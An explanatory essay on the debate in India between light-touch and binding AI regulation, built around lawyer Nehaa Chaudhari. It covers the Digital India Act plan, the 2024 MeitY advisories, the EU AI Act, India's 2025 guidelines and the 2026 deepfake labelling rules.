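# Nehaa Chaudhari on light-touch and binding AI regulation in India

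## Nehaa Chaudhari and the 2023 plan for a Digital India Act

Nehaa Chaudhari is an Indian technology lawyer and a partner at Ikigai Law, a firm with offices in New Delhi and Bengaluru. One of the larger open questions in Indian technology law is whether to regulate artificial intelligence with a light touch or with binding rules. Light-touch regulation relies on existing laws, voluntary guidelines and narrow amendments, without a general AI statute. Binding regulation imposes legal duties written specifically for AI, backed by penalties or orders. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering an AI law, but according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, officials were signalling a possible shift towards one by mid-2026.

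Chaudhari's own position is hard to establish. Searches by name found no signed article, interview or press quotation in which Chaudhari says whether India needs an AI law or discusses the Digital India Act, the 2023 proposal that would have brought AI into a new general statute. Newspaper archives may hold some. The searches did find a career history and two panels that Chaudhari moderated, but a moderator's role is to draw out other people's views.

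### Chaudhari's career and the firm's clients

Chaudhari came to technology policy through copyright. As a programme officer at the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation, Chaudhari worked on intellectual property and openness, with a particular interest in the exceptions that let people use copyrighted work without permission. Legal60's *Ikigai Law to become equity partnership, promotes Nehaa Chaudhari, Aparajita Srivastava* dates that job from May 2013 to December 2016. Chaudhari joined Ikigai Law in November 2017 to lead its public policy work and became an equity partner in June 2020. A biography in ITechLaw's *2026 International India Conference Agenda* describes Chaudhari as head of the firm's technology advisory and public policy practice. At that conference, Chaudhari moderated a session on privacy, and another lawyer moderated the one on generative AI.

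Chaudhari's law firm, Ikigai, has clients with a financial interest in AI regulation. The legal directory Chambers lists Microsoft, the payments company Razorpay and the delivery company Swiggy among them, and says the firm advised Peak XV Partners, a venture capital investor, on how AI regulation across South East Asia would affect its investments. Businesses like these would have to comply with a binding AI law, or would own shares in companies that had to. But Chambers also lists the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy and would probably draft any such law. The firm's commercial interests are therefore mixed, and its client list is not a reliable guide to Chaudhari's opinion.

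### What existing law covers

Many Indian laws applied to AI in 2023, though none was about AI. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024 Comparisons* (2024), a guide by the law firm Spice Route Legal, found no specific Indian law on AI and pointed lawyers to other frameworks, including copyright, patent and criminal law. Criminal law against fraud, for example, also covers fraud committed with a cloned voice.

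The most relevant law is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main law on digital services. Under section 79, intermediaries (services that store, transmit or host electronic records for others, such as social media platforms) are generally not liable for what their users post. This protection is known as safe harbour. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) explains that an intermediary loses safe harbour and becomes liable alongside the wrongdoer if it breaks the government's 2021 due diligence rules or defies a court or government order.

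An AI company sometimes counts as an intermediary, according to Chandan, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) in *TMT 2025*. It depends on how AI is used in each case and on whether the platform meets the test in section 79, which partly concerns whether the service selects or modifies the information it carries. A video site that hosts a deepfake made elsewhere looks like an ordinary intermediary, but it is much harder to see how a chatbot could qualify, because it composes its own answers.

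Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) in August 2023 to replace the privacy provisions of the IT Act, but it was not yet in force when Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2024* (2024) appeared. Such a law can apply to a developer who trains a model on people's records, but it does little for a patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice.

Regulators of particular industries can go further within those industries. In 2025, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published a report on AI in finance. It proposed audits scaled to risk, incident reporting and board-approved AI policies, according to a summary by NeGD, the government's e-governance division. The central bank can press the lenders it supervises to adopt such measures, but it has no comparable power over an employer who screens job applicants with AI.

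That leaves gaps, and ministries have tried to fill some of them with advisories, which are written instructions to companies, issued without new legislation and of disputed legal force. Their practical force comes from safe harbour. Law School Policy Review (2026) describes how the government's advisories treated platforms offering AI services as intermediaries and advised them to take certain precautions over AI-generated content if they wanted to keep their protection. The ministry does not need a new penalty, because a company that loses safe harbour is exposed to lawsuits and prosecutions it would otherwise escape. But if a chatbot maker was never an intermediary, this threat has no effect, because the company has no safe harbour to lose.

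A statute, unlike a ministry's letter, can put duties on developers whether or not they are intermediaries, set fines, and create a regulator with power to inspect a system before it reaches the public. A ministry can also make binding rules under an existing act, but only within the limits of that act. India's first binding AI-specific duties came from rules of this type, made under the IT Act to cover deepfakes and other synthetic media. The rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, apply only to intermediaries. The light-touch and binding approaches overlap, since a narrow amendment can carry binding duties.

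### The government's signals in 2023

The plan for a new statute came before the statement that India was not considering one. On 9 March 2023, MeitY presented the proposed Digital India Act, which would replace the IT Act, at a consultation in Bengaluru. Inc42's *Digital India Act* (2023) reported that the ministry released the slides the next day. The ministry listed the regulation of high-risk AI systems among the subjects for the new act.

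The phrase "high-risk" on a slide commits the government to very little, because it has no legal effect until a law specifies which systems qualify, what their makers must do and who checks. The ministry was not promising that kind of detail. After the consultation, the law firm Khaitan & Co (2023) expected the act to set out guiding principles in a broad framework covering the open internet, online safety and trust, and accountability. Under such an act, Parliament sets the general duties and the government later adds the specifics through rules, which it can change without another vote. That suits a technology that changes every few months, but a company would know little about its obligations until the government issued the rules.

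The little detail in the AI part of the plan came from Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY. According to *Government holds dialogue on principles of Digital India Act*, the government would not ban anything in the "innovation space" unless it was linked with user harm, and it wanted to lead in AI with defined guardrails. Chandrasekhar also pointed out that recent digital laws had given start-ups exemptions or extra time to comply.

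In April 2023, the government told Parliament that it "is not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) quotes this statement as one example of official wavering since 2022. Two months later, the ministry indicated that it would regulate AI after all, through the Digital India Act. Chandrasekhar explained that India would regulate AI, like anything else, "through the prism of user harm".

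Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, called this a U-turn. The change looks less dramatic given that high-risk AI had been on the ministry's list since March. The statements are compatible if the April one ruled out a separate AI law and any brake on the industry's growth, but left room for AI provisions in a general digital statute. It is unclear whether anyone in government had that distinction in mind. Carnegie found that the back-and-forth had caused some confusion, which is not surprising because a company planning a product in the summer of 2023 could have quoted the government to support expecting either AI regulation or none.

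The user harm test also did not settle when the government would act or whose harm would count. A list of high-risk systems puts duties on developers before anyone is hurt. A harm test could do the same if officials predicted harms and legislated against them, or it could mean acting only after the damage was done. Chandrasekhar saw "minimal threat to jobs as of now", arguing that AI could do tasks but not reason. Mehra, who teaches chemical engineering and policy at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, replied that many low-skill jobs consist of such routine tasks, and that India has a great many of these jobs. A test limited to users' harm would not cover a clerk who loses a job to software, because the clerk is not a user of that software.

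### Chaudhari's panel and the arguments of the time

Chaudhari's one documented appearance in this debate was the same summer, as moderator of the panel discussion at a colloquium on AI safety and cybersecurity in New Delhi. Ikigai Law, Microsoft and the industry association NASSCOM held the colloquium on 6 June 2023. The speakers came from IBM, Mastercard, Tata Consultancy Services, NASSCOM and Ashoka University, along with a former consultant to the national security secretariat. One audience member asked how India should best regulate AI.

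Ikigai Law's *Our Key Takeaways From The Colloquium On AI Safety And Cybersecurity* (2023) records a position between the two camps. The panellists thought self-regulation could suit AI if the government backed it with hard limits, for instance on what AI could be used for. They did not want India to copy China's draft rules on generative AI. The write-up gives no basis for assuming that Chaudhari, who chaired the discussion, shared these views. It attributes no remark to Chaudhari, and three other Ikigai lawyers prepared it. The panel's views are also a weak guide to Indian opinion at large, because four of the six panellists worked for technology or payments companies or their trade body.

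No comment by Chaudhari on the proposed act or on the April statement turned up either. Other people did argue the point in public.

In August 2023, Mehra argued for waiting because a comprehensive law might quickly go out of date. Mehra cited the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, which had paid little attention to generative AI until ChatGPT appeared. The most basic AI development was also happening outside India. Mehra advised cataloguing the specific harms that India might face, then dealing with each through an existing agency or a targeted regulation. The government had set up seven working groups on AI, whose tasks included identifying regulatory issues, but their reports, due in mid-June, were not yet public.

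Mehra endorsed risk-based regulation but objected to rushing into a single big statute. The weak point in this argument is waiting for a full catalogue of harms before legislating. Companies know most about how their systems fail, but they have little reason to disclose failures without a legal duty to report them, so the catalogue may take a long time. A narrow reporting duty would avoid this problem and fit Mehra's preference for targeted rules.

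In its slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), MeitY argued for a new law on the grounds that the IT Act was 22 years old and dated from the early days of the internet, before modern e-commerce and social media. The old act's mandate was limited to the legal recognition of electronic records, transactions and signatures. The ministry also saw an urgent need for a dedicated body to decide online civil and criminal cases. Yajas Setlur, a partner at the law firm JSA, likewise said the reason for a new act was that the old one dated from the internet's early days.

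This is a convincing argument for replacing the IT Act but an incomplete one for regulating AI, because an old law can need replacing without the new one needing a chapter on AI. The gap in section 79 supports the ministry's position better. If the government's main regulatory tool applies only to intermediaries, and the companies that build AI models may not be intermediaries, then someone has to write a duty that covers those companies.

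Putting that duty inside a rewrite of all internet law had the drawback of tying it to much broader changes. Apar Gupta, a lawyer who then headed the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in NDTV's *Need More Deliberations On Digital India Act Objectives* (2023) that the act was attempting too much at once. By September, MediaNama's *Draft Digital India Bill* had carried a report that the bill might end automatic safe harbour and have the government license it instead. That change, in the same bill as the AI provisions, would have altered the legal position of every platform in the country.

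### What became of the bill

A draft of the act was due at the end of April 2023 but had not appeared when Taylor Wessing published *Rewriting India's decades-old technology laws in 2023* in May. At some later point, a headline on the government's Digital India website quoted Chandrasekhar as saying that the draft was ready and would be out soon. In June 2024, Index on Censorship's *Looking forward* still described the act as "on the horizon". That month, the digital rights group SFLC.in held a discussion of emerging technologies under the bill, which its *Regulating Emerging Technologies under proposed DIB* describes as a proposal.

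No published bill text has turned up, though the ministry may have released or circulated one. The act did not become law in time to affect AI regulation, and the government made its 2026 deepfake rules under the IT Act, which the Digital India Act was supposed to replace. In the meantime MeitY had only its existing powers, which it used in March 2024 to send AI companies an advisory.

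## The March 2024 advisory and the cost of regulatory uncertainty

The advisory followed a row over an answer from Google's Gemini. According to datenschutz notizen's *A Tale of Two Advisories*, a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that he had been accused of pursuing policies some experts called fascist. Chandrasekhar accused Google of violating Indian IT law and posted on X that being unreliable did not exempt an AI platform from the law. MeitY issued the advisory shortly afterwards, on 1 March 2024, and withdrew its most controversial requirement two weeks later.

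### What the two advisories required

The first advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), covered "all intermediaries / platforms". Its most contested clause required companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet", and to label the output as possibly wrong. Their systems also could not permit bias, discrimination or threats to the integrity of elections. Intermediaries whose tools could produce deepfakes or misinformation had to attach a permanent label or identifier to make the content traceable. MeitY wanted immediate compliance and a status report from every intermediary within 15 days.

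The letter made no exception for small companies, but on 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the permission requirement was only for large platforms and "will not apply to startups", as Rediff's *AI Advisory* reported. According to Lokmat Times' *AI Startups Don't Need To Seek MeitY Permission Before Launch*, he also called permission, labelling and disclosure an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. That comparison is doubtful because the advisory gave companies no immunity in return for seeking permission, though a clear warning might help a company defend itself in court.

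On the same day, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, exempted companies that were not large social networks, rather than start-ups as the other minister had. AZB & Partners, a law firm, reports in its clause-by-clause comparison, *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), that Vaishnaw said the advisory was for "significant social media intermediaries". The 2021 rules define that term, and Tripathy's *Analysis* (2024) gives the threshold as five million registered users in India.

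MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, the day before the status reports were due. Ikigai Law's *A Roundtable On AI* (2024) describes the new version as exempting start-ups, among other changes, while other law firms reported that it dropped the permission requirement. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, which restates the new text closely, lists only the permission requirement and the status report as deletions. AZB & Partners found that the new advisory still applied to all intermediaries and platforms, and that MeitY had written none of the ministers' clarifications into it, so the start-up exemption existed only in the ministers' statements.

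The confusion may have come from who received the advisory. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the ministry sent the replacement to eight large services, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and the Indian social network ShareChat, and that the same eight had received the 1 March advisory. The text covered every intermediary, but a start-up that received no copy could reasonably have concluded that the ministry was not interested in it.

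The replacement was also stricter in two small ways. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) notes that companies now had to keep out content unlawful under any Indian law, and that the identifiers had to trace anyone who altered a deepfake as well as its creator. JSA also thought the duties had spread from "significant/large" platforms to all platforms, but the first advisory never contained that limit, which came from the minister's post.

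### Whether companies had to obey

MeitY did not specify which legal power it was using. The subject line of the 1 March letter refers to the IT Act and the 2021 due diligence rules in general, and the text mentions Rule 3(1)(b), which requires intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting content such as impersonation and deliberate misinformation. Tripathy traced that rule to section 87 of the act, which lets the government make rules for intermediaries. Nothing in Rule 3 requires a company to get a model approved. Tripathy therefore considered the permission clause arguably an overreach, since it amounted to a licensing system that the act did not authorise. Ranjana Adhikari, a partner at IndusLaw, similarly said in the press report *GenAI advisory* that it was unclear which provision the ministry had relied on or would cite to enforce the requirement.

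Vaishnaw said on 4 March that the advisory was not legally binding, and AZB & Partners reached the same view of its replacement. Tripathy agreed only in part. Much of the replacement explains what Rule 3 already requires, so a company that ignored it might break the rule even if the advisory itself had no legal force. An intermediary that broke the rule would lose its safe harbour, as the government has told the Parliament of India.

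Tripathy's reading is the most convincing because it takes the clauses separately. A company that let users spread unlawful content with its AI tools was breaking Rule 3 regardless of the advisory, but one that launched an "unreliable" model without permission was breaking no identifiable rule. The ministry's warning of prosecution fits this reading, since it covered breaches of the IT Act and the rules and did not mention breaches of the advisory. Press reports omitted that distinction and described a threat of criminal action for not complying with the advisory. A company that skipped the permission step would probably have won in court, but it would have had to fight the ministry that regulates it.

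Tripathy also expected intermediaries to pass their obligations on by contract, asking the developers whose models they used for warranties, audits and promises to cover losses. A developer that was not itself an intermediary could then be bound by its customers to requirements that the government had no power to impose on it directly.

### A chatbot launch on 2 March

Suppose a large Indian start-up had planned to release a chatbot on Saturday 2 March 2024. This is close to a real case, as Republic World (2024) reported that users were then criticising a chatbot from Ola, the Indian ride-hailing company, for errors about basic events.

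The start-up's lawyers would first have asked whether the advisory covered the company. The start-up might not have been an intermediary, but the advisory also covered "platforms", a word that neither the IT Act nor the rules define. ISAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, asked whether the word meant only the big social media services.

They would then have asked whether the chatbot was "unreliable". All chatbots make mistakes, and the advisory set no acceptable error rate. Tripathy pointed out that India had no testing standard, certification or recognised laboratory for showing that a model was reliable enough. So on a cautious reading, every chatbot in the country needed permission.

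If the start-up decided to apply, it had little more than an email address for the ministry's cyber law group. The letter did not set out what to submit, how long a decision would take or on what grounds officials could refuse. The company also could not tell what would happen if it went ahead without permission.

| The start-up's question | After the ministers spoke on 4 March | After the replacement on 15 March |
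|---|---|---|
| Does this cover us? | Probably not, but the text had not changed | Yes if it is an intermediary; "platform" still had no definition |
| Is our chatbot "unreliable"? | No answer | No answer, but the result was a label, not a need for permission |
| How do we get permission? | No procedure | No permission needed |
| What if we ignore it? | Not binding, according to Vaishnaw | Still a warning of prosecution for breaking the IT Act or rules |

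On 2 March, the sensible choice for a company was to delay its launch. A delay hurts a startup relying on money from its last funding round more than it hurts Google. This is why founders complained that the advisory "kills startups" and favoured giants that could afford testing and approvals, as Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* reported. By 16 March, a startup that had waited could launch with a warning about errors, but it had lost two weeks.

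JSA still found no guidance on which kinds of label were acceptable, and thought it odd to recommend a "consent popup" when the aim was to inform users, not to get their consent. The tracing requirement was even harder to meet because it covered text as well as images and sound, and a user can strip any hidden identifier from a chatbot's answer by retyping it. Tripathy warned that tagging would be slow and expensive, and noted that WhatsApp had already struggled technically to trace where messages came from.

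### The Bengaluru roundtable

Ikigai Law held a roundtable on AI in Bengaluru on 5 March, the day after the ministers' statements. Its 20 participants were founders and AI heads of start-ups, venture capital investors, lawyers employed by start-ups and investment firms, and policy advisers. The firm's description of the group includes no government officials, consumer organisations or digital rights groups, and none of the big platforms that had received the advisory. The firm said it wanted to give the AI industry a voice in policy, and its summary of the discussion is a useful record of what that industry wanted.

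Everyone in the room considered the advisory a knee-jerk response. The lawyers said that ministers' later clarifications did not help. Participants gave the example of start-ups valued at over a billion dollars, which could not tell whether they were exempt as start-ups or covered as large platforms. Some participants also questioned the advisory's legal basis and asked what sanctions applied.

But the participants still saw a role for the government in AI. Investors said "baseline certainty" from appropriate regulation made them more confident, because they could take commercial risks without worrying about legal ones. Some speakers wanted objective standards and certifications with specific checklists. Others preferred to wait and see how the technology developed while the government built its capacity to assess harms.

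Several speakers favoured graded rules, under which a company's duties depend on the risk or harm its product creates. Founders complained that their obligations were already out of proportion to the harm they could do, citing the data protection officer under the DPDP Act, which they called a huge cost. Graded rules would help a small company with a harmless product, but they might not give it certainty, because someone would still have to decide each product's grade, and that is the same kind of question as whether a model is "unreliable".

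Participants disagreed about a self-regulatory body that would draw up safety parameters and share them with the government. Supporters thought it could increase trust in AI. Others doubted that it would achieve much and pointed to competing interests among its members. One speaker suggested modelling it on IN-SPACe, which regulates and promotes India's private space industry, with industry members serving limited terms. That would give the body official standing but leave the conflict of interest, since members would still be writing rules for their own companies and competitors.

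It is not known whether Chaudhari took part. The summary, published on 27 May 2024, is credited to the firm and names no author, moderator or speaker, so Chaudhari's omission is not evidence of absence, even though Ikigai Law named Chaudhari as moderator in its write-up of the 2023 colloquium. The firm also covered the second advisory in its newsletter, *TechTicker Issue 54* (2024), again without attributing the text to Chaudhari. No statement by Chaudhari on either advisory, or on regulatory uncertainty, was found for March to December 2024.

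### Does uncertainty favour a light touch?

The March 2024 episode happened under a light-touch system. No act of Parliament set out what the government could demand of an AI developer, so officials could ask developers to seek permission and drop the request two weeks later. The episode therefore only weakly supports the argument, often made by companies, that uncertainty is a reason to regulate less.

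Dhruv Garg, a lawyer and technology policy adviser quoted in *GenAI advisory*, argued that aims as serious as election integrity need a firm statutory basis, precise definitions and predictable enforcement, and that "piecemeal regulation is not the answer". This is the opposite of the industry's usual conclusion, but it is compatible with the investors' wish for baseline certainty. For example, a law requiring every chatbot to carry a specified warning would be binding and would cost something, but a founder could read it and know what to do.

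Supporters of a light touch can reasonably reply that the permission clause was an attempt at licensing, not light-touch regulation, and that the ministry dropped it once companies objected. They can add that a statute may be as vague as an advisory and is harder to withdraw. The proposed Digital India Act, for example, was to regulate "high-risk" AI but did not define the term. Drafting a statute also takes years, during which nobody knows what the final text will require.

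These replies show that a statute does not guarantee certainty, but not that going without one provides it. A company relying on light-touch regulation has to trust the government to keep to it, and in March 2024 the government did not. Uncertainty is a good argument for publishing definitions, procedures and a legal basis before making demands, but it does not settle how strict the rules should be.

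The best defence of the advisories is that the government had to act quickly. A general election was weeks away, and a fake video of a candidate can reach millions of voters before anyone corrects it. Parliament could hardly have passed an AI law before the voting. Officials had also tried gentler methods. In February 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that MeitY had held several meetings with leading platforms about deepfakes. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly defended the revised advisory as a balanced way to support AI's growth while warning against misuse.

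This justifies the labelling and tracing clauses much better than the permission clause. Unreliable models are not the cause of the deepfake problem, since a well-tested video generator makes a more convincing fake than a poor one. Unreliable chatbots can still damage an election, for example by giving voters the wrong polling date, but a warning label deals with at least part of that risk and takes effect at once. On 15 March, MeitY kept the clauses that best fitted the emergency.

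MeitY did not need an advisory to act quickly, either. According to AZB & Partners, it indicated in January 2024 that it might amend Rule 3(1)(b) to cover AI models if the Digital India Act took too long. An amendment would have been binding, with a clear legal basis and room for definitions, and would not have needed a new act. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *MEITY advisory* noted that the ministry had made no such change and that the requirements rested on an advisory alone. According to Mondaq's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal Of Prohibited Content From Platforms*, MeitY later issued another advisory as a continuation of the March one. It did not put AI labelling into binding rules until 2026.

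## The EU AI Act, India's 2025 guidelines and the 2026 move towards a law

While MeitY was relying on advisories, the European Union passed the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to *The Impact of the EU AI Act*, from the New York State Bar Association, the Act also covers companies outside Europe, much as the EU's privacy law does. An Indian developer with European customers therefore has to comply with it whatever India decides.

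There is no known comparison by Chaudhari of India and the EU, and no known comment by Chaudhari on India's 2025 guidelines, the 2026 labelling rules or the proposed AI law, so there is no evidence of a change of view. Chaudhari co-chaired the ITechLaw India Conference in early 2026, which covered AI governance among other subjects, but Ikigai Law's *TechTicker Edition 74* (2026) quotes nothing Chaudhari said there. The firm's lawyers also spoke on panels at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February, and recordings may contain a relevant statement.

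### How the EU AI Act works

The EU act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and manipulation. It allows high-risk uses in fields such as healthcare, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but imposes strict duties on transparency, documentation, human oversight and risk management, according to Mondaq's *AI regulation in a fragmented world*. It places no new duties on most other software, such as spam filters.

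Some transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. A company that provides a chatbot has to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Under Article 50(4), a company that publishes a deepfake has to disclose that AI made or altered it. In *The new AI labelling rules for deployers in the advertising supply chain* (2026), Lewis Silkin expects this to cover a lot of advertising. The disclosure duty also applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it.

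General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules because their developers cannot know every use in advance. Developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents. Bar & Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?* gives August 2025 as the start date for these rules. However, the act delayed the European Commission's power to impose fines under them until a year later.

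A company that uses a banned system risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For small companies and start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

The bans have applied since February 2025, and most of the high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Searches did not confirm the dates the EU finally adopted. The proposal gives some support to Indians who are wary of a big statute, because the EU wrote the duties before anyone had worked out in detail how to meet them.

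### A loan-scoring tool under both systems

Suppose a company in Bengaluru makes a tool that reads loan applicants' bank records and gives each person a score. It sells the tool to one bank in Germany and another in India.

For the German sale, the tool is high-risk because Annex III of the EU act lists assessing people's creditworthiness. Once the high-risk duties apply, the company has to examine its training data for bias, set up a risk management system, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. It also has to design the tool so that bank staff can understand a score and override it. Credit scoring does not require an outside inspector, so the company then assesses its own compliance. It also has to register the tool in an EU database and appoint a representative in the EU.

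The German bank has duties too. It must assess the tool's effect on people's rights before first using it, assign trained staff to oversee it and tell applicants about it. A rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain what part the score played in the decision. European privacy law already gave borrowers some protection by restricting automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

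The EU act does much less to compensate the applicant, because its fines go to public authorities. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make it easier for injured people to sue, but withdrew it in 2025, as Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *One year on from SCHUFA and MEITY* recounts. A rejected borrower seeking damages must rely on older law, as in India.

For the Indian sale, the company has no AI-specific duties. It is probably not an intermediary, and India's 2026 rules on synthetic media would not cover a credit score. The obligations fall mostly on the bank. Under the Reserve Bank's fair practices code, banks are to give written reasons for rejecting a loan and may not discriminate by sex, caste or religion. If a company is likely to use personal data to make a decision about someone, the DPDP Act requires it to ensure that the data is complete and accurate. But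 the government delayed most of the act's duties for 18 months from November 2025, and the act gives no right to an explanation of an automated decision.

The Indian applicant has more protection than the phrase "no AI law" suggests. The harder problem is discovering that a model is biased. Suppose the tool marks down people from certain districts where most residents belong to one caste. The bank's letter would correctly give a low score as the reason. No applicant could see the pattern from a single letter, because it shows up only across thousands of decisions. The EU act makes the developer look for it before selling the tool. In India the Reserve Bank could require banks to look for it, but its committee's proposal for audits does not bind banks.

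### India's guidelines

India developed its alternative to a statute over 2025. In January a government subcommittee published a report for public comment. The subcommittee proposed a committee of ministries and regulators to coordinate AI policy, a technical secretariat to support it and a database of AI incidents. It also recommended that agencies make better use of existing laws.

Opinion outside government was similar. Research that the Carnegie Endowment discussed in a podcast the same month found broad agreement that India did not need a new AI law and should strengthen its existing ones, with targeted regulation where necessary. But the people consulted disagreed about the risks of AI, the gaps in existing law and whether self-regulation was enough. The consensus was therefore weaker than it sounds, because whether a country needs an AI law depends on those questions.

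MeitY appointed a drafting committee in July 2025 and released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November. JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025) traces the seven principles, or "sutras", to the Reserve Bank committee's report. They are trust, putting people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, AI that is understandable by design, and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most are too general for anyone to object to or break. "Innovation over restraint" has more content because it gives officials a reason to favour innovation when the evidence is unclear.

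The guidelines also recommend new institutions. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, names an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute. In 2026 Nadkarni reported that the secretary of MeitY chairs the expert committee and that its work will shape how India regulates AI and what companies must do to comply. The members Nadkarni names come from academia and three industry bodies, including NASSCOM, and none represents consumers, borrowers or workers. These institutions can advise and coordinate, but no AI statute empowers them to enter a company's premises, demand its records or fine it.

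Mandal, Neema and Jain (2025), in *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines*, call the approach "lightweight" and adaptive. It relies on existing laws, with targeted amendments where those fall short. The guidelines themselves identify one such gap in the IT Act's definition of an intermediary. A company faces no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, although it can still be liable under any law it breaks.

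### Is existing law enough?

SCC Online's *Human-centric AI legislative framework in India* argues that the guidelines barely explain why India should keep to its current laws when AI differs so much from earlier technology. It says the IT Act and the DPDP Act assume traditional software, whose behaviour depends on how someone coded it. This objection is weak for voice-cloning fraud, which criminal law already covers. It is more convincing for a chatbot's bad medical advice, because a law that depends on what someone knew or intended is hard to apply to an answer that nobody at the company wrote or foresaw.

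Other critics have gone further. Pavan Duggal, a technology lawyer, said in May 2026 that India's steps on AI governance were not enough and that the country needed a dedicated law, The Tribune reported in *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate*. Patel's *India bets big on existing laws to regulate AI* (2026) described the government's approach as a gamble.

The usual reply is that India should enforce its existing laws before adding to them. S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary and most senior civil servant, said in December 2025 that India already had many laws and that he was inclined to avoid a new one "unless you absolutely have to". He named the DPDP Act as one that could deal with emerging issues, according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) says consumer protection law may also cover deepfakes, impersonation and automated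 fraud, though it predicts more AI-specific obligations over time.

This reply works well for crimes like voice-cloning fraud. The victim knows about the loss, and the main obstacle is finding the culprit. The same police and courts would handle a new offence of AI fraud.

It works badly for the loan-scoring tool. Applicants cannot complain about a bias they cannot see, and stricter enforcement will not help them unless someone is required to test the tool and keep the results. The Reserve Bank could impose that duty without a general AI law. So the example supports binding rules for credit scoring but does not show that India needs a statute as broad as the EU's.

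Some supporters of the existing laws also have doubts about enforcement. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, spoke on the Carnegie Endowment podcast episode *Data, AI, and the Laws Trying to Keep Up*. According to Audible's summary, he argued that India does not need a sweeping EU-style law yet, but that its data protection regime has gaps in enforcement and deterrence and may struggle with large-scale misuse of data. If he is right about both, delaying an AI law makes sense only if the government fixes the enforcement gaps in the meantime.

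### The labelling rules of February 2026

The deepfake rules that took effect in February 2026 amended the 2021 due diligence rules. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic AI-generated images, sound and video. MeitY had asked for labels and traceable identifiers in the 2024 advisories, and the amendment gave it a clear legal basis for requiring them.

Platforms must label AI-generated content and embed markers that show its origin, and larger platforms must ask users to declare such content before posting it. Ikigai Law's *Tech Ticker Edition 75* (2026) lists four categories that platforms must take down altogether: deepfakes of real people, synthetic voices used for impersonation, fabricated documents and intimate images shared without consent. Routine edits, such as brightening a photo, are exempt. Companies whose tools generate synthetic media must also use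 technical measures to stop users from making illegal content, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

The most disputed change was to the deadlines. Platforms now have three hours to obey a takedown order, down from 36. The firm's newsletter says the three-hour deadline applies to complaints, but Hogan Lovells says it applies to government and court orders. The difference matters because platforms receive far more user complaints than official orders. For intimate images shared without consent, the newsletter gives a limit of two hours.

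Google, Meta, ShareChat and several industry bodies raised concerns about how to put the rules into practice. Digital policy experts warned that such short deadlines would push platforms towards automated systems that remove lawful posts along with unlawful ones. This objection is serious, because a platform may lose its safe harbour if it misses a deadline but loses very little if it wrongly deletes a satirical video. It therefore has a strong incentive to delete posts before checking whether they are lawful. At a meeting with industry on 25 February, MeitY refused to relax the timetable.

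Platforms must also remind users every three months, instead of once a year, of the consequences of breaking their rules, the law firm Freshfields notes. They must tell users of AI tools that if they make unlawful synthetic content, the platform may have to disclose their identity. Hogan Lovells says this can include disclosure to the victim.

The EU's labelling duty in Article 50(4) has a similar aim, but it applies to whoever uses AI to make the content and publishes it, such as an advertiser, while India's rules work through the platform. India's approach suits a country where a regulator could never pursue every user who posts a fake. But the Indian rules, as CMS describes them, cover only audio and visual content, so an AI-written news story with no human editor would need a disclosure in the EU but no label in India.

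The rules also still rely on safe harbour, which was already a weakness. Rutuja Pol, a lawyer at Ikigai Law, said in the press that they perpetuated a flaw in how the law classifies intermediaries. The newsletter lists press comments on the rules by Pol and two other Ikigai lawyers, but none by Chaudhari.

### From existing law to a new one

On 11 June 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told the Press Trust of India news agency that the country needed a new AI-specific law. Nadkarni reports his reason as being that the world of AI was very different from the one in which Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. That cannot explain the timing, because the Act was already 25 years old when the ministry's guidelines relied on it in November 2025, and MeitY had used its age to argue for the Digital India Act in 2023.

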